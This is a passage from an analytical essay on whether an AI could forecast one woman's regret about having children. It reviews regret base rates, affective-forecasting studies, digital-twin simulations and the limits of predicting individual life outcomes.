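Some researchers hope that AI can make a person's future self feel less like a stranger. A digital twin is a language model that uses one person's data to try to answer as that person would. Villiger imagines simulating parenthood in Nadia's digital twin, so that it would change as she would, and then letting her chat with it.

Villiger doubts that anyone can yet build an accurate imitation of a person's future self. He thinks this is especially far off for parenthood, because how a parent changes depends partly on the particular child. He also doubts that even an accurate one would help much. Nadia would be talking to something that imitates her future self but has never raised a child. Villiger sees no reason why this would make her future self less alien to her than talking to a real parent who was like her before having children.

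A simpler system of this kind, *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), lets people aged 18 to 30 chat with a simulation of themselves at 60. Users first describe their lives, including high and low points, and say what they hope for at 60 in their work, finances and family. A language model (GPT-3.5) turns their answers into a set of memories for the simulation. For instance, if a user hopes to teach biology in Boston, the simulation is a retired teacher who fondly recalls helping a struggling pupil to pass. Another program ages the user's photograph before the chat begins.

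The researchers randomly assigned 344 people to the system or to one of three comparison groups. On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.68 points on average among those who used the system, and rose by 0.21 among those who only filled in the before-and-after surveys. Users also felt more connected to their future selves. But the researchers took these measurements straight after the session and did not test whether the simulated lives resembled how anyone's life turned out.

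The design makes it unlikely that they would. The instructions to the model describe the 60-year-old as "successful" in the user's chosen career and ask for happy family stories. They also have the character mention that the future might be different, but its life story still comes from the user's present hopes. If Nadia used such a system, she would probably meet a contented mother if she wrote that she hoped for two children, and a contented traveller if she wrote that she hoped to travel and stay childless. Neither character's lack of regret would be evidence about whether Nadia would regret her choice.

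Users also reported that their simulated future self's values seemed consistent with their own. Pataranutaporn and colleagues see this as a benefit because it may reassure people that their core identity can last while the details of their lives change. This consistency is a defect when the choice is transformative, because the simulation leaves out the change in values that makes the choice transformative.

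The researchers do not present these characters as forecasts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that an inaccurate picture of the future could harm people's present behaviour, and that people might rely too much on such systems when making decisions. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), an experiment with 192 young adults facing major decisions, studied the effects of meeting several future selves who took different paths. It describes these selves as "simulations, not prophecies". To turn one into a forecast, its makers would need to know how people like the user had fared on each path.

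## How often do people regret such choices, and can they be identified beforehand?

An AI that gives Nadia a probability has to start from a base rate, then check whether anything it knows about her should raise or lower it. Published rates of regret about parenthood range from 4% to 29%. The low figure is the share of parents in a British survey who would have no children if they could start again, and the high figure is the share in the Swiss survey who regret parenthood at least sometimes. Part of the gap exists because researchers ask about regret in different ways.

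### Scoring regret

Medical researchers often use the Decision Regret Scale, which asks patients how far they agree with five statements about a decision. The statements are that it was right, that they regret it, that they would choose the same again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) explain in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* that each answer counts 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with 0 for the least regretful answer, and that the score is the average of the five. Moving one answer by one step therefore changes the score by 5 points.

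Researchers disagree about how high a score must be to count as regret. A patient who agrees, but not strongly, with the three favourable statements and disagrees, but not strongly, with the two unfavourable ones scores 25 on each answer, and so 25 overall. Most people would call this patient content. Becerra-Perez and colleagues class a score of 25 as mild regret, while *Decision regret among couples experiencing infertility*, a study of people who had consulted a fertility specialist, classes it as moderate-to-severe regret.

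Some researchers use an even lower threshold. *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy* (Hirtsiefer, Kümmel and colleagues, 2026) followed 419 men in Germany and Austria for a year after surgery to remove a cancerous prostate. The researchers counted a score of 10 or more out of 100 as "high" regret, which a man can reach by answering "agree" instead of "strongly agree" twice. By that standard, 124 of the 401 men with a score (31%) had high regret, though the average score was only 9.

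The reported rate of regret can vary several-fold depending on the cut-off score used. Becerra-Perez and colleagues surveyed 258 Canadian patients two weeks after they had made a decision with a family doctor. Counting any score above 0 as regret gives a rate of 57%, while a cut-off of 30 gives 12%.

Some people can also regret a choice even when average regret is low. *Timing of ileocolic resection for Crohn's disease* (Husnoo, Nongrum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 171 British patients who had had part of the bowel removed. Their median regret score was 5 out of 100, but 15 of them (8.8%) wished they had never had the operation. Another 43% wished they had had it sooner. That is regret about timing, so it would not falsify a prediction that they would not regret the operation.

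### "Would you do it again?"

A single question avoids the problem of cut-offs, but its wording matters just as much. For example, researchers have asked living kidney donors about regret in several ways.

Holscher, Leanza and colleagues (2018), in *Anxiety, depression, and regret of donation in living kidney donors*, asked people who had donated a kidney at Johns Hopkins Hospital a median of six years earlier whether they would offer to do so again. Of 749 donors, 16 (2.1%) said "probably not" or "definitely not", and earlier studies had found between 0% and 7%. But in *Adaptive Personality Traits and Psychosocial Correlates among Living Kidney Donors*, about 24% of donors reported some regret, an average of seven years after donating. The two groups may really differ, but the gap could also come from the questions, since someone with a little regret could easily say they would donate again.

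The review *Living Kidney Donation* cites a long-term Swedish study in which fewer than 1% of donors reported regret. It also cites a British study of 190 people, in which 7.5% of those who gave a kidney to a particular recipient regretted it, compared with 3.7% of those who did not choose the recipient.

Asking whether people would make the same choice again can also give a higher figure than asking about regret. In the Romanian study *Long-term psychosocial and socioeconomic outcomes after living kidney donation*, only two donors (1.5%) reported regret about nine years after donating, but about 14, a tenth of the sample, would not donate again. This combines a third of the 18 donors whose remaining kidney worked poorly with 6.8% of the other 118. Some of them may have thought that donating was right at the time without wanting to repeat it. A systematic review, *Psychological Impact of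 Living Kidney Donation*, found some donors who regret donating but would do it again, and others who don't regret it but would not.

Some parents appear to regret having children yet say they would have them again. In Britain, YouGov found that 8% of parents regretted having children, but in a separate survey only 4% said they would have none if they could start again. Ivanski recruited 59 parents from online communities for people who regret parenthood, and 18 of them (31%) said they would become parents again.

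Much of the other evidence on parents comes from *How many parents regret having children* (Piotrowski, 2021), which presents two Polish surveys and reviews earlier polls. *Regrets?* (Shtrauchler, 2016), a news report, described one of those polls, by YouGov in Germany, as showing that "one in five" parents regret having children.

| Parents asked | What counted as regret | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
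| US, aged over 45, 2013 | Would have no children if starting again | 7% | Piotrowski, citing Gallup |
| Germany, 2,045 parents, 2016 | Fully agree that they would not want children if choosing again | 8% | Piotrowski, citing YouGov |
| Same poll | Fully or rather agree | 19% of mothers, 20% of fathers | Shtrauchler |
| Britain | Regret having children now | 8% | YouGov |
| Britain, separate survey | Would have no children if starting again | 4% | YouGov |
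| Poland, 1,175 parents aged 18–40 | Would choose a life without children | 13.6% | Piotrowski |
| Poland, 1,280 parents aged 18–30 | Would choose a life without children | 10.7% | Piotrowski |
| Canada, 462 parents recruited online | Would not become a parent again | 10.2% | Ivanski |

Piotrowski compares the Polish figures with the 8% of German parents who fully agreed, and concludes that regret is more common in Poland. He suggests that Poland's strict abortion law and lower incomes may be the reason, and argues that the two countries' questions were too similar to explain the gap. But the Polish parents could only choose between a life with children and one without, and a German parent who "rather agreed" might well have chosen the one without. The Polish 13.6% lies between the 8% of German parents who fully agreed and the 19% who fully or rather agreed, so Polish parents may not regret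 parenthood more often.

None of these rates is obviously the right one for Nadia. Asking parents whether they would choose a life without children comes close to measuring regret, defined as wishing one had chosen otherwise. Rates from questions of this kind mostly fall between 4% and 14%.

Regret rates are higher for sterilisation. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) used a large national survey of women who had undergone the operation. In 2022–23, 21.3% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes" when asked whether they wanted to reverse it, down from 26.8% in 2006–10. The figure for "definitely yes" alone was 13.5%.

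Wanting a reversal can differ from regret. A woman with a new partner may want her fertility back and still be glad that she could not conceive in her previous marriage. Another may wish she had never had the operation but not want more surgery. Chiang and colleagues also lacked usable answers from 17.8% of the sterilised women in the latest survey, partly because they excluded those who answered "don't know".

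### Who answers, and when

People who regret a choice may be less willing to answer questions about it. In *Decisional Regret and Long-term Quality of Life After Artificial Urinary Sphincter Implantation*, Roth, Beisland and colleagues (2025) wrote to 104 Norwegian men who had received an implant to stop urine leaking after prostate surgery. Of the 91 who replied, 25% had needed another operation, compared with 46% of the 13 who did not reply. With so few men in the second group, the difference could be due to chance. But men who needed another operation had much more regret, so the true level of regret may be higher than the level among those who replied.

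A low response rate leaves more room for error. Only 41% of the Crohn's patients whom Husnoo and colleagues contacted completed the survey. If the other patients were twice as likely to wish they had never had the operation, the true figure would be about 14% instead of 8.8%. The true figure could also be lower than 8.8%, since unhappy patients may be especially keen to reply.

The timing of a survey also matters. Three months after receiving the implant, 61% of the Norwegian men needed no pads, but at a median of almost seven years only 16.5% needed none. A survey at three months would have reached the men when their continence was best, although Roth and colleagues did not find significantly more regret among those whose leakage had worsened most.

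Younger British parents are more likely to regret having children. YouGov found that 13% of parents aged 25 to 34 regretted it, and another 9% had regretted it in the past. Among parents aged 55 and over, 6% regretted it and another 4% had in the past.

The older and younger parents are different people, so comparing them doesn't establish that regret fades as children grow up. If many of the older parents had once shared the regrets of today's young parents, we would expect more than 4% to say that they used to have regrets. Perhaps earlier generations regretted parenthood less, or perhaps parents forget regrets they no longer have. Only a study that followed the same parents for decades could show which explanation is right. For Nadia, who wants to know about age 44, the rate for parents with ten-year-old children would be more useful than the rate for either group.

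People may also persuade themselves afterwards that they chose well, especially when they cannot undo the choice. A forecast of no regret is still true if the person sincerely prefers the life they chose, whether that preference comes from rationalisation or from a parent's love for her child.

Hidden regret is a more serious problem because it makes the estimated base rate too low. Ivanski quotes a mother who tried to tell her friends about her regret and "was immediately silenced". Kidney donors may have a similar reason to keep quiet, particularly when the hospital that removed the kidney is asking. Researchers can't tell from one questionnaire answer whether someone has changed their mind or is hiding what they think.

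### Predictors that arrive too late

Medical papers often report "predictors" of regret, by which they usually mean factors that were correlated with regret among the patients studied. Many of these factors become known only after the choice.

In the prostate study, Hirtsiefer and colleagues collected information before surgery and a year after it. They compared men with high and low regret on many facts known beforehand, including age, education, income, marital status, tumour stage, earlier erection problems, whether they had sought a second opinion and how they had shared the decision with their doctors. None of these differed significantly between the two groups.

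The type of operation did differ. Half of the men with high regret had had open rather than robot-assisted surgery, compared with 37% of those with low regret. But this difference was not significant in the regression, a statistical model that considers several factors together. (The averages suggest that the regret score here concerned the type of operation rather than the decision to have one, though men's scores for the two decisions were similar.)

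The men with high regret differed from the others in how their bodies worked a year later. Men with more urinary symptoms had somewhat over twice the odds of high regret, and men with poor sexual function had about three times the odds. The odds are the number of men with high regret divided by the number without it. The abstract and the results table give slightly different figures. A sign that the cancer might be returning made no significant difference, though few men had one.

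*Treatment Regret in Patients Undergoing Minimally Invasive Treatments for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia* (Lombardo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) found much the same among 155 Italian men with enlarged prostates. Age, weight, prostate size and symptom severity before treatment did not predict regret. But men without regret had gained about 7 millilitres per second in peak urine flow, while those with regret had gained almost none. Among the Norwegian men with implants, the only significant predictor was repeat surgery, which was associated with a regret score 18 points higher on average.

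In the Crohn's study, open surgery, complications, unhappiness with scars and poor body image were all associated with more regret. When Husnoo and colleagues analysed these factors together with how much patients had shared in the decision, only sharing in the decision still predicted regret. Doctors can involve patients more before surgery. But patients described the decision a median of more than four years afterward, and those who regretted the operation may have remembered having less say than they did.

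In the Polish surveys, too, some of the strongest predictors describe the parent's life at the time of the survey. In the survey with the larger age range, 27.3% of single parents would choose a life without children, compared with 9.8% of married ones. Nadia has a partner, but the AI cannot know whether they will still be together in ten years. Being single also identifies few of the parents who regret, since only about 24 of the 160 in that survey were single, while 72 were married.

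Nor can the AI improve its forecast by listing everything that might go wrong. In the second Polish survey, 15.7% of parents whose child had a chronic illness or disability regretted parenthood, compared with 9.8% of other parents. About 15% of the parents had such a child. Someone who doesn't know which group she will be in therefore faces a risk of

0.15 × 15.7% + 0.85 × 9.8% = 10.7%

which is the rate for the whole survey. The illness would help to predict regret only if the AI could foresee that this particular child was more likely than average to be ill.

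### Predictors available beforehand

Age at sterilisation is one of the clearest predictors of regret available beforehand. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* cites a study that followed women for up to 14 years after the operation. Of those who were 30 or younger at the time, 20.3% regretted it, compared with 5.9% of older women. Chiang and colleagues found that women sterilised at 30 or younger had about twice the odds of wanting a reversal, after adjusting for factors such as income and number of children.

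Age probably predicts regret partly because a younger woman has more time for her life to change. According to *Sterilization, Infecundity, and Reproductive Autonomy in Rural, Suburban, and Urban America*, recent research links wanting a reversal with the end of one relationship and the start of another. A forecaster cannot foresee a particular divorce, but can know that a woman of 25 is more likely than a woman of 40 to divorce before she is past childbearing. Even so, about four in five of the younger women did not regret sterilization.

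The choice of option can also help predict regret. In the Italian study, 7% of men treated with a water jet had significant regret, compared with 31% of those treated with steam and 33% of those who received small implants to hold the prostate open. A patient can know these figures before choosing. But the men were not assigned to treatments at random, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the men who received each treatment.

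People who didn't want children beforehand may be more likely to regret having them. Ivanski found that parents who recalled more negative attitudes towards having children tended to have more regret, but warns that regretful parents may remember their childless lives more fondly. For *‘It wasn’t what I was suited for’*, Bodin (2023) interviewed six Swedish mothers who had never longed for children and now regretted having them. Their accounts show how pressure from other people can lead someone into motherhood. But because all six had regrets, the interviews can't establish how many women with the same doubts end up glad they had children.

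Piotrowski found that regretful parents reported more abuse and neglect in their own childhoods, which happened long before the choice. On a five-point scale of emotional abuse, regretful parents averaged 2.44 and other parents 1.77. Scores varied so much within each group that many regretful parents reported less abuse than many other parents.

Nadia's indecision may be more relevant. Psychologists call uncertainty about which option to take "decisional conflict", which includes feeling uninformed, unsupported or unclear about one's own values. Becerra-Perez and colleagues measured it in their Canadian patients straight after the consultation, and it was the strongest predictor of regret two weeks later. The measurement didn't strictly precede the choice, but researchers could ask the same questions a day earlier. Two weeks is a very short gap, though, so some patients may have had the same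 doubt both times, which the researchers called conflict the first time and regret the second.

To justifiably predict regret from such associations, an AI would need a model that used only information available before the choice, and evidence that the model worked on people whose data were not used to build it. None of the studies of regret described here provides this. They looked for predictors in the same patients whose regret the predictors were meant to explain, and some patterns in one group of patients arise by chance and will not recur in another.

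Estimates of who will regret a choice are least reliable when few people regret it. Holscher and colleagues found that donors with signs of anxiety were 5.7 times as likely to regret donating, but only 16 donors had any regret, so the plausible range was wide, from 1.2 to 27 times. Donors also took the anxiety test years after donating, at the same time as they answered the question about regret.

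### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose someone did build a questionnaire that predicts regret from information available before the choice. How much a person like Nadia could learn from it depends heavily on the base rate of regret, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 people who make some choice will regret it. An AI that tells all of them "you will not regret it" is right 92% of the time but identifies none of the 80. Now suppose a questionnaire correctly flags half of the 80 and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 920. It flags 40 + 184 = 224 people and clears the other 776.

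| | Will regret | Will not regret | Total | Chance of no regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 40 | 736 | 776 | 95% |
| Flagged | 40 | 184 | 224 | 82% |
| Everyone | 80 | 920 | 1,000 | 92% |

People the AI clears have about a 95% chance of not regretting their choice, only slightly higher than the 92% for the whole group. Most of the people it flags won't regret their choice either. If the AI predicted regret for everyone it flagged and no regret for everyone else, it would be right 776 times out of 1,000. Predicting no regret for everyone would be right 920 times.

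The questionnaire could still be worth using, because it separates people with an 18% chance of regret from people with a 5% chance. So the AI should report the percentages instead of turning them into a yes-or-no prediction.

The Canadian figures on decisional conflict are similar to this example. Among the 251 patients with complete data, 28 had a regret score of 30 or more. Flagging patients with high decisional conflict would have identified 11 of those 28, along with 39 of the other 223. The chance of avoiding that much regret was 92% for patients without high conflict, 78% for those with it, and 89% overall.

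The questionnaire would have to be far better to justify saying something close to an outright "you will not regret it". Suppose it caught 72 of the 80 people who would have regrets and wrongly flagged only 46 of the other 920. It would clear 882 people, of whom 8 would have regrets, so a cleared person's chance of no regret would be about 99%. None of the predictors described above is nearly that accurate.

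Nadia has been unable to decide, so a measure of decisional conflict would probably flag her. If decisional conflict predicted regret about parenthood as well as it did regret among the Canadian patients, her risk would be about twice the average, but she would still be more likely than not to avoid regret. However, those patients were mostly deciding about matters such as tests, treatments and follow-up appointments, and their regret was measured at most two weeks later. To estimate how Nadia's indecision affects her risk, an AI would need data that followed undecided people through ten years of parenthood.

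## How well do people predict their own regret?

Nadia can forecast her regret without an AI by imagining life with a child and asking herself how she would feel. An AI's forecast helps her only if it is better than her own or adds something to it. Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings "affective forecasts" and have tested them mostly on events much smaller than parenthood.

### Missing a train by a minute

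The best-known test of how well people predict regret is *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (2004), by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Carey Morewedge, Jane Risen and Timothy Wilson. The researchers asked subway passengers how much regret they would feel if they missed their train narrowly or by a wide margin. The passengers expected to feel more regret if they missed it narrowly. But people who had actually missed a train narrowly reported no more regret than people who had missed one by a wide margin.

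The researchers found the same thing in a game. Players arranged household products by price in two different ways, then bet on one arrangement. They expected to feel more regret if the other arrangement was right than if both were wrong, but players who lost felt about the same amount of regret in either case.

Gilbert and his co-authors think people overlook how readily they will excuse themselves. A passenger who imagines missing a train expects to think "if only I had skipped that coffee", but after missing it blames the slow ticket machine.

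Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, noticed that the losers in the game had been offered a consolation prize, which might have made losing feel like a small win. They ran a similar game without one and got the opposite result. Players marked their regret on a line 225 millimetres long. Those who imagined a narrow loss marked it at 104 millimetres on average, and those who experienced one marked it at 145 millimetres. The real losers were also more cautious in a card game that followed, where 78% of them declined to risk their winnings on one more card, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined losing.

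This experiment was small, and the analysis left out 12 of the 30 people who had narrowly lost, because those 12 suspected that the games were rigged or that they would not be paid. They felt less regret than the other 18. Including them would lower the average from 145 to about 125, which is still above 104.

Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, also found errors in both directions. People overpredicted their regret after failing in a negotiation, but slightly underpredicted it when they got better marks than expected. So it would be wrong to tell Nadia that people always overestimate their regret. If consolations make regret milder than expected, love for the child may be a large one, though it was not enough for the regretful parents in Ivanski's study.

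### Immune neglect

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) gives a more general explanation of why people overestimate how long they will feel bad. It uses the term "psychological immune system" for the ways people make bad events bearable, such as finding reasons why they never really wanted a job they didn't get. Immune neglect is the failure to account for this system when predicting one's feelings.

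In one of their studies, students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness two months after one would be 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had been through a break-up in the past two months averaged 5.42, about the same as those who had never had one. But single students accurately predicted how happy people in relationships were. This pattern fits immune neglect, which should distort only predictions about bad events.

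Another study asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the five years after being denied tenure. Their predictions averaged 3.42, while people who had been denied tenure reported an average of 4.71. But only seven people had been denied it recently enough to be included in the comparison, and only about a third of the assistant professors replied.

Another cause of such errors is "focalism", which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe as overestimating how much one will think about an event. Football fans who imagine their team winning forget that they will also have deadlines at work. Wilson and Gilbert call the general tendency to overestimate the strength and duration of future feelings the "impact bias".

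Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that part of this bias comes from how researchers ask questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general", which they may take to mean how happy they will be about the event. Later, the researchers ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the event, so the two answers may concern different things. Levine and colleagues tested this with students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. The students accurately predicted how happy they would feel about the result, but overestimated its effect on their happiness in general.

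In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that Levine's team had left contrary studies out of the meta-analysis in their paper and misclassified others. For feelings about an event, reported right after it, Levine's team had found no overestimation on average. Wilson and Gilbert recalculated the average from much the same research and found an overestimation of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

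Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied with an experiment modelled on one from 1998. People read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the whole story and rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. The average was lower, at 3.41, for those who answered two questions about how well written and engaging the story was before rating their feelings, and 2.93 for those who watched a neutral two-minute video first. People seem to predict their immediate reaction fairly well but to overlook how quickly their attention shifts to other things.

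If Levine and colleagues are right, Nadia may be fairly good at predicting how strongly she would feel when asked "Do you regret having a child?", because that question is about the event itself. She would be more likely to overestimate how much regret would affect her mood on an ordinary day.

These experiments measured how strongly people feel after a given outcome. Nadia needs to know how likely she is to regret her choice at all, and someone can overestimate how painful regret would be while judging its probability correctly. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. This is probably easier for a break-up than for parenthood, which brings many good and bad feelings. Whether Nadia regrets her choice will also depend on what she thinks of the life she gave up.

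### Expecting to stay the same

People may also mispredict regret because they misjudge how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered.

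At every age analysed, people expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older reported having changed over the past one. This held for personality, for basic values such as success and security, and for preferences such as favourite music and best friend. For values and preferences, the gap was smaller among older people. In a separate experiment, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

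Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the finding relies on people's memories of their past selves, and that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out by using an American survey that measured the same people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, agreement was 0.52 between the two sets of survey results, 0.51 between remembered and present personalities, and 0.65 between predicted and present ones. So people remembered about as much change as the survey found, but predicted less.

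This check is weaker than it looks. People answer tests inconsistently, so two tests taken ten years apart will differ somewhat even if their personalities stay the same. The 0.52 therefore overstates real change, and memories that match it may overstate change too.

The science writer Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose each of five preferences independently has a 30% chance of changing. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, but the chance that all five will is only 17% (0.7^5). So someone who answers "the same" for each preference may still expect some of them to change.

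The preference study is open to this objection. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which Quoidbach and colleagues reduced to "same" or "different". With the full scale, the effect was still significant but only about a third as large. The researchers also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which avoids Ellenberg's problem, and the illusion appeared there too.

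Researchers have since also debated whether the illusion exists for life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019) questioned it, and Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson defended it in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020). The illusion probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

If Nadia has this illusion, she will judge motherhood at 44 too much by what she cares about at 34. She could then overestimate her regret if she would come to care less about the things a child displaces, or underestimate it if she wants a child now but would later come to value her freedom more. Reports from parents avoid this problem because the parents have already changed.

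### Asking someone who has been there

Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson (2009) tested whether other people's reports help people predict their own feelings in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*. Female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Those who saw the other woman's rating predicted more accurately. A second experiment, about how students would feel when a peer evaluated them, gave the same result. Even so, participants thought information about the event itself would be the better guide.

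A rating from someone who has had the experience already reflects details people fail to imagine, such as how quickly the date became awkward. The student doesn't need to know why the other woman enjoyed it, only that the two of them are likely to react similarly. A forecast based on parents like Nadia works the same way.

But parenthood differs from a speed date. Both women met the same man for five minutes, whereas every parent has a different child and raises it in different circumstances, so any one parent is a poor guide. Suppose 11% of parents regret having children, as in the German panel survey, and Nadia's risk is average. If she asked one parent at random and expected to feel the same way, she would be wrong about 20% of the time (2 × 0.11 × 0.89). If she ignored that parent and expected no regret, she would be wrong 11% of the time. An AI that draws on thousands of parents therefore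 has an advantage over a friend who can describe only one experience.

The size of a transformative change could also make it harder to imagine accurately. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, point out that a transformative experience changes a person's surroundings as well as the person. New parents see different people, have less time and wake to a crying baby, and people tend to underestimate how much such circumstances affect behaviour. If this makes imagination less accurate, other people's reports might improve on it even more for parenthood than for a date. However, Mathony and Messerli's meta-analysis did not find that people's predictions are any worse for transformative outcomes. The speed-dating result supports using reports from similar people, but we can't infer from it how much more accurate they would be than Nadia's own guess.

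### Things done and things left undone

The idea that people mostly regret what they did not do owes much to *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994), by the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec. People's biggest regrets from the past week were split about evenly between things they had done and things they had not done, but when they looked back on their whole lives, most named something they had not done.

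Yeung and Feldman (2022) repeated four of the original studies with 988 Americans. They found the pattern in three, though it was weaker than in the originals, but not in the fourth.

Related research suggests why some regrets about inaction last. Keinan and Kivetz found in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people regret resisting a temptation more as time passes. According to the blog Skeptophilia, Davidai and Gilovich found that regrets about not becoming the person one wanted to be last longer than regrets about failing in a duty, and that people do less to cope with them. In *The One That Got Away*, people were more likely to feel regret when they never learned how the rejected option would have turned out, partly because they overestimated it. Whichever life Nadia chooses, she will never learn how the other would have turned out.

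None of this shows that she is more likely to regret staying childless. People leave far more undone than they do, so most of their regrets could be about inaction even if each missed opportunity were less likely to cause regret than each action. It is also unclear which option counts as inaction, since deciding at 34 not to have children and telling her partner so is itself an action.

### What a base rate can correct

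An AI that knows only the base rate can still correct people who overestimate their chance of regret. Suppose 1,000 people are about to become parents, and 110 of them will regret it. Before the birth, 200 of them put their chance of regret at 60%, and the other 800 put it at 35%. In the event, 44 of the 200 have regrets (22%), as do 66 of the 800 (about 8%). (Apart from the overall 11%, these numbers are invented.)

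The parents' forecasts have some discrimination, since the more worried group is at higher risk, but they are badly calibrated. An AI that gives everyone an 11% chance of regret is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish higher-risk parents from lower-risk ones. By one measure, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (counting regret as 1 and no regret as 0), the parents score 0.181 and the AI scores 0.098. Lower is better, so the AI does much better even though it uses no information about individual parents.

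The parents' worries are still useful for prediction. An AI that had seen how earlier forecasts turned out could replace "60%" with 22% and "35%" with 8%, which would improve the score slightly, to 0.095. The parents would have beaten the base rate if they had given those numbers themselves. What people say about themselves is often informative in this way, as decisional conflict was among the Canadian patients and as stated intentions are in predicting births.

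None of these experiments asked prospective parents how likely they were to regret having a child, so we don't know whether they overestimate the risk as these imaginary parents do. But Nadia can still check her own guess against the base rate of 11%. If she thinks she has a 40% chance of regret, she can ask why her risk would be almost four times the average. Her indecision might justify doubling the 11%, if the Canadian result carried over to parenthood. She would need another reason to go from 22% to 40%, and being able to vividly imagine regretting it at four in the morning is not a good reason.

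## How accurately can models predict one person's life and attitudes?

Researchers have tested how well models predict facts about individuals, such as household income, the birth of a child, opinions and satisfaction with life. None of the tests described here measured how well models predict regret, but they indicate how much detailed personal data improves a model's predictions. If what an AI knows about Nadia doesn't improve its prediction, it can only give her the base rate.

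### R-squared and skill

A common score for such predictions is R-squared (R²). It compares a model's errors with the errors one would make by predicting the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, a model no more accurate than predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and a less accurate model scores below 0. For a yes-or-no outcome such as regret, the outcome counts as 1 or 0, the prediction is a probability, and predicting the average means giving everyone the base rate.

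Of the 1,000 imaginary parents in the earlier example, 110 will regret having a child. Giving all of them an 11% chance of regret produces an average squared error of 0.098. The parents' own forecasts had an error of 0.181, so their R² is 1 − 0.181/0.098, or about −0.85. Correcting those forecasts to 22% for the worried parents and 8% for the rest reduces the error to 0.095, which gives an R² of 0.03. An AI that correctly gave 700 of the parents a 2% chance of regret and the other 300 a 32% chance would have an R² of 0.19.

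So a model with a low R² can still be useful, for example for estimating whether a person's risk is 2% or 32%. But an R² close to 1 would require almost certain and correct predictions about each parent.

Researchers need to calculate R² on people whose data they did not use to build the model, because a model that uses thousands of facts can otherwise look accurate by chance.

A high R² can also make a model look better than it is if the outcome was easy to predict. Weather forecasters therefore compare their models with a very simple forecast, such as that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. A model's improvement over a simple benchmark is called its skill. When researchers measure skill with R², they subtract the benchmark's R² from the model's.

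### Hundreds of outcomes, few good predictions

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used data on more than 4,200 families with children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers received data from the child's birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) report 160 submitted models, with a best R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. The winning models did only modestly better than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

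Six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection. So Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including family income, the child's health and whether the home was dark inside. They had more than 15,000 variables from the first nine years and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model using four fifths of the families, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every family had been used for testing.

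The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was highest, at 0.63, for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent, followed by height at 0.62. Body mass index, skin colour, weight and household income were all above 0.5. Most of these persist over time. For example, a tall nine-year-old usually becomes a tall fifteen-year-old, and the study had measured the children's height at nine. A model predicting whether Nadia will regret having her first child would have no earlier measurement of that regret to use.

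Median skill was 0.01 when the benchmark was a regression on one variable, which a computer picked because it had the strongest linear association with the outcome. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was only 0.06. The one-variable regression did better than the elaborate model for 31% of outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of picking the best model from limited data.

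Height was an exception, with a skill of 0.29. The elaborate model scored 0.62, while the benchmark, a simple regression that used only the child's sex, scored 0.33. But the elaborate model did no better than a simple regression with one obvious extra predictor. When the child's height compared with other children at age nine was added, the simple regression also scored 0.62.

Two smaller patterns are mildly encouraging for predicting regret. Outcomes about only a parent were easier to predict than outcomes about only the child (a median R² of 0.11 versus 0.02), and Nadia is an adult. Scales that combine several questions were easier to predict than other outcomes (0.06 versus 0.02), probably because quirks in single answers cancel out. A model may therefore predict a score on the five-statement Decision Regret Scale better than the answer to one question about regret.

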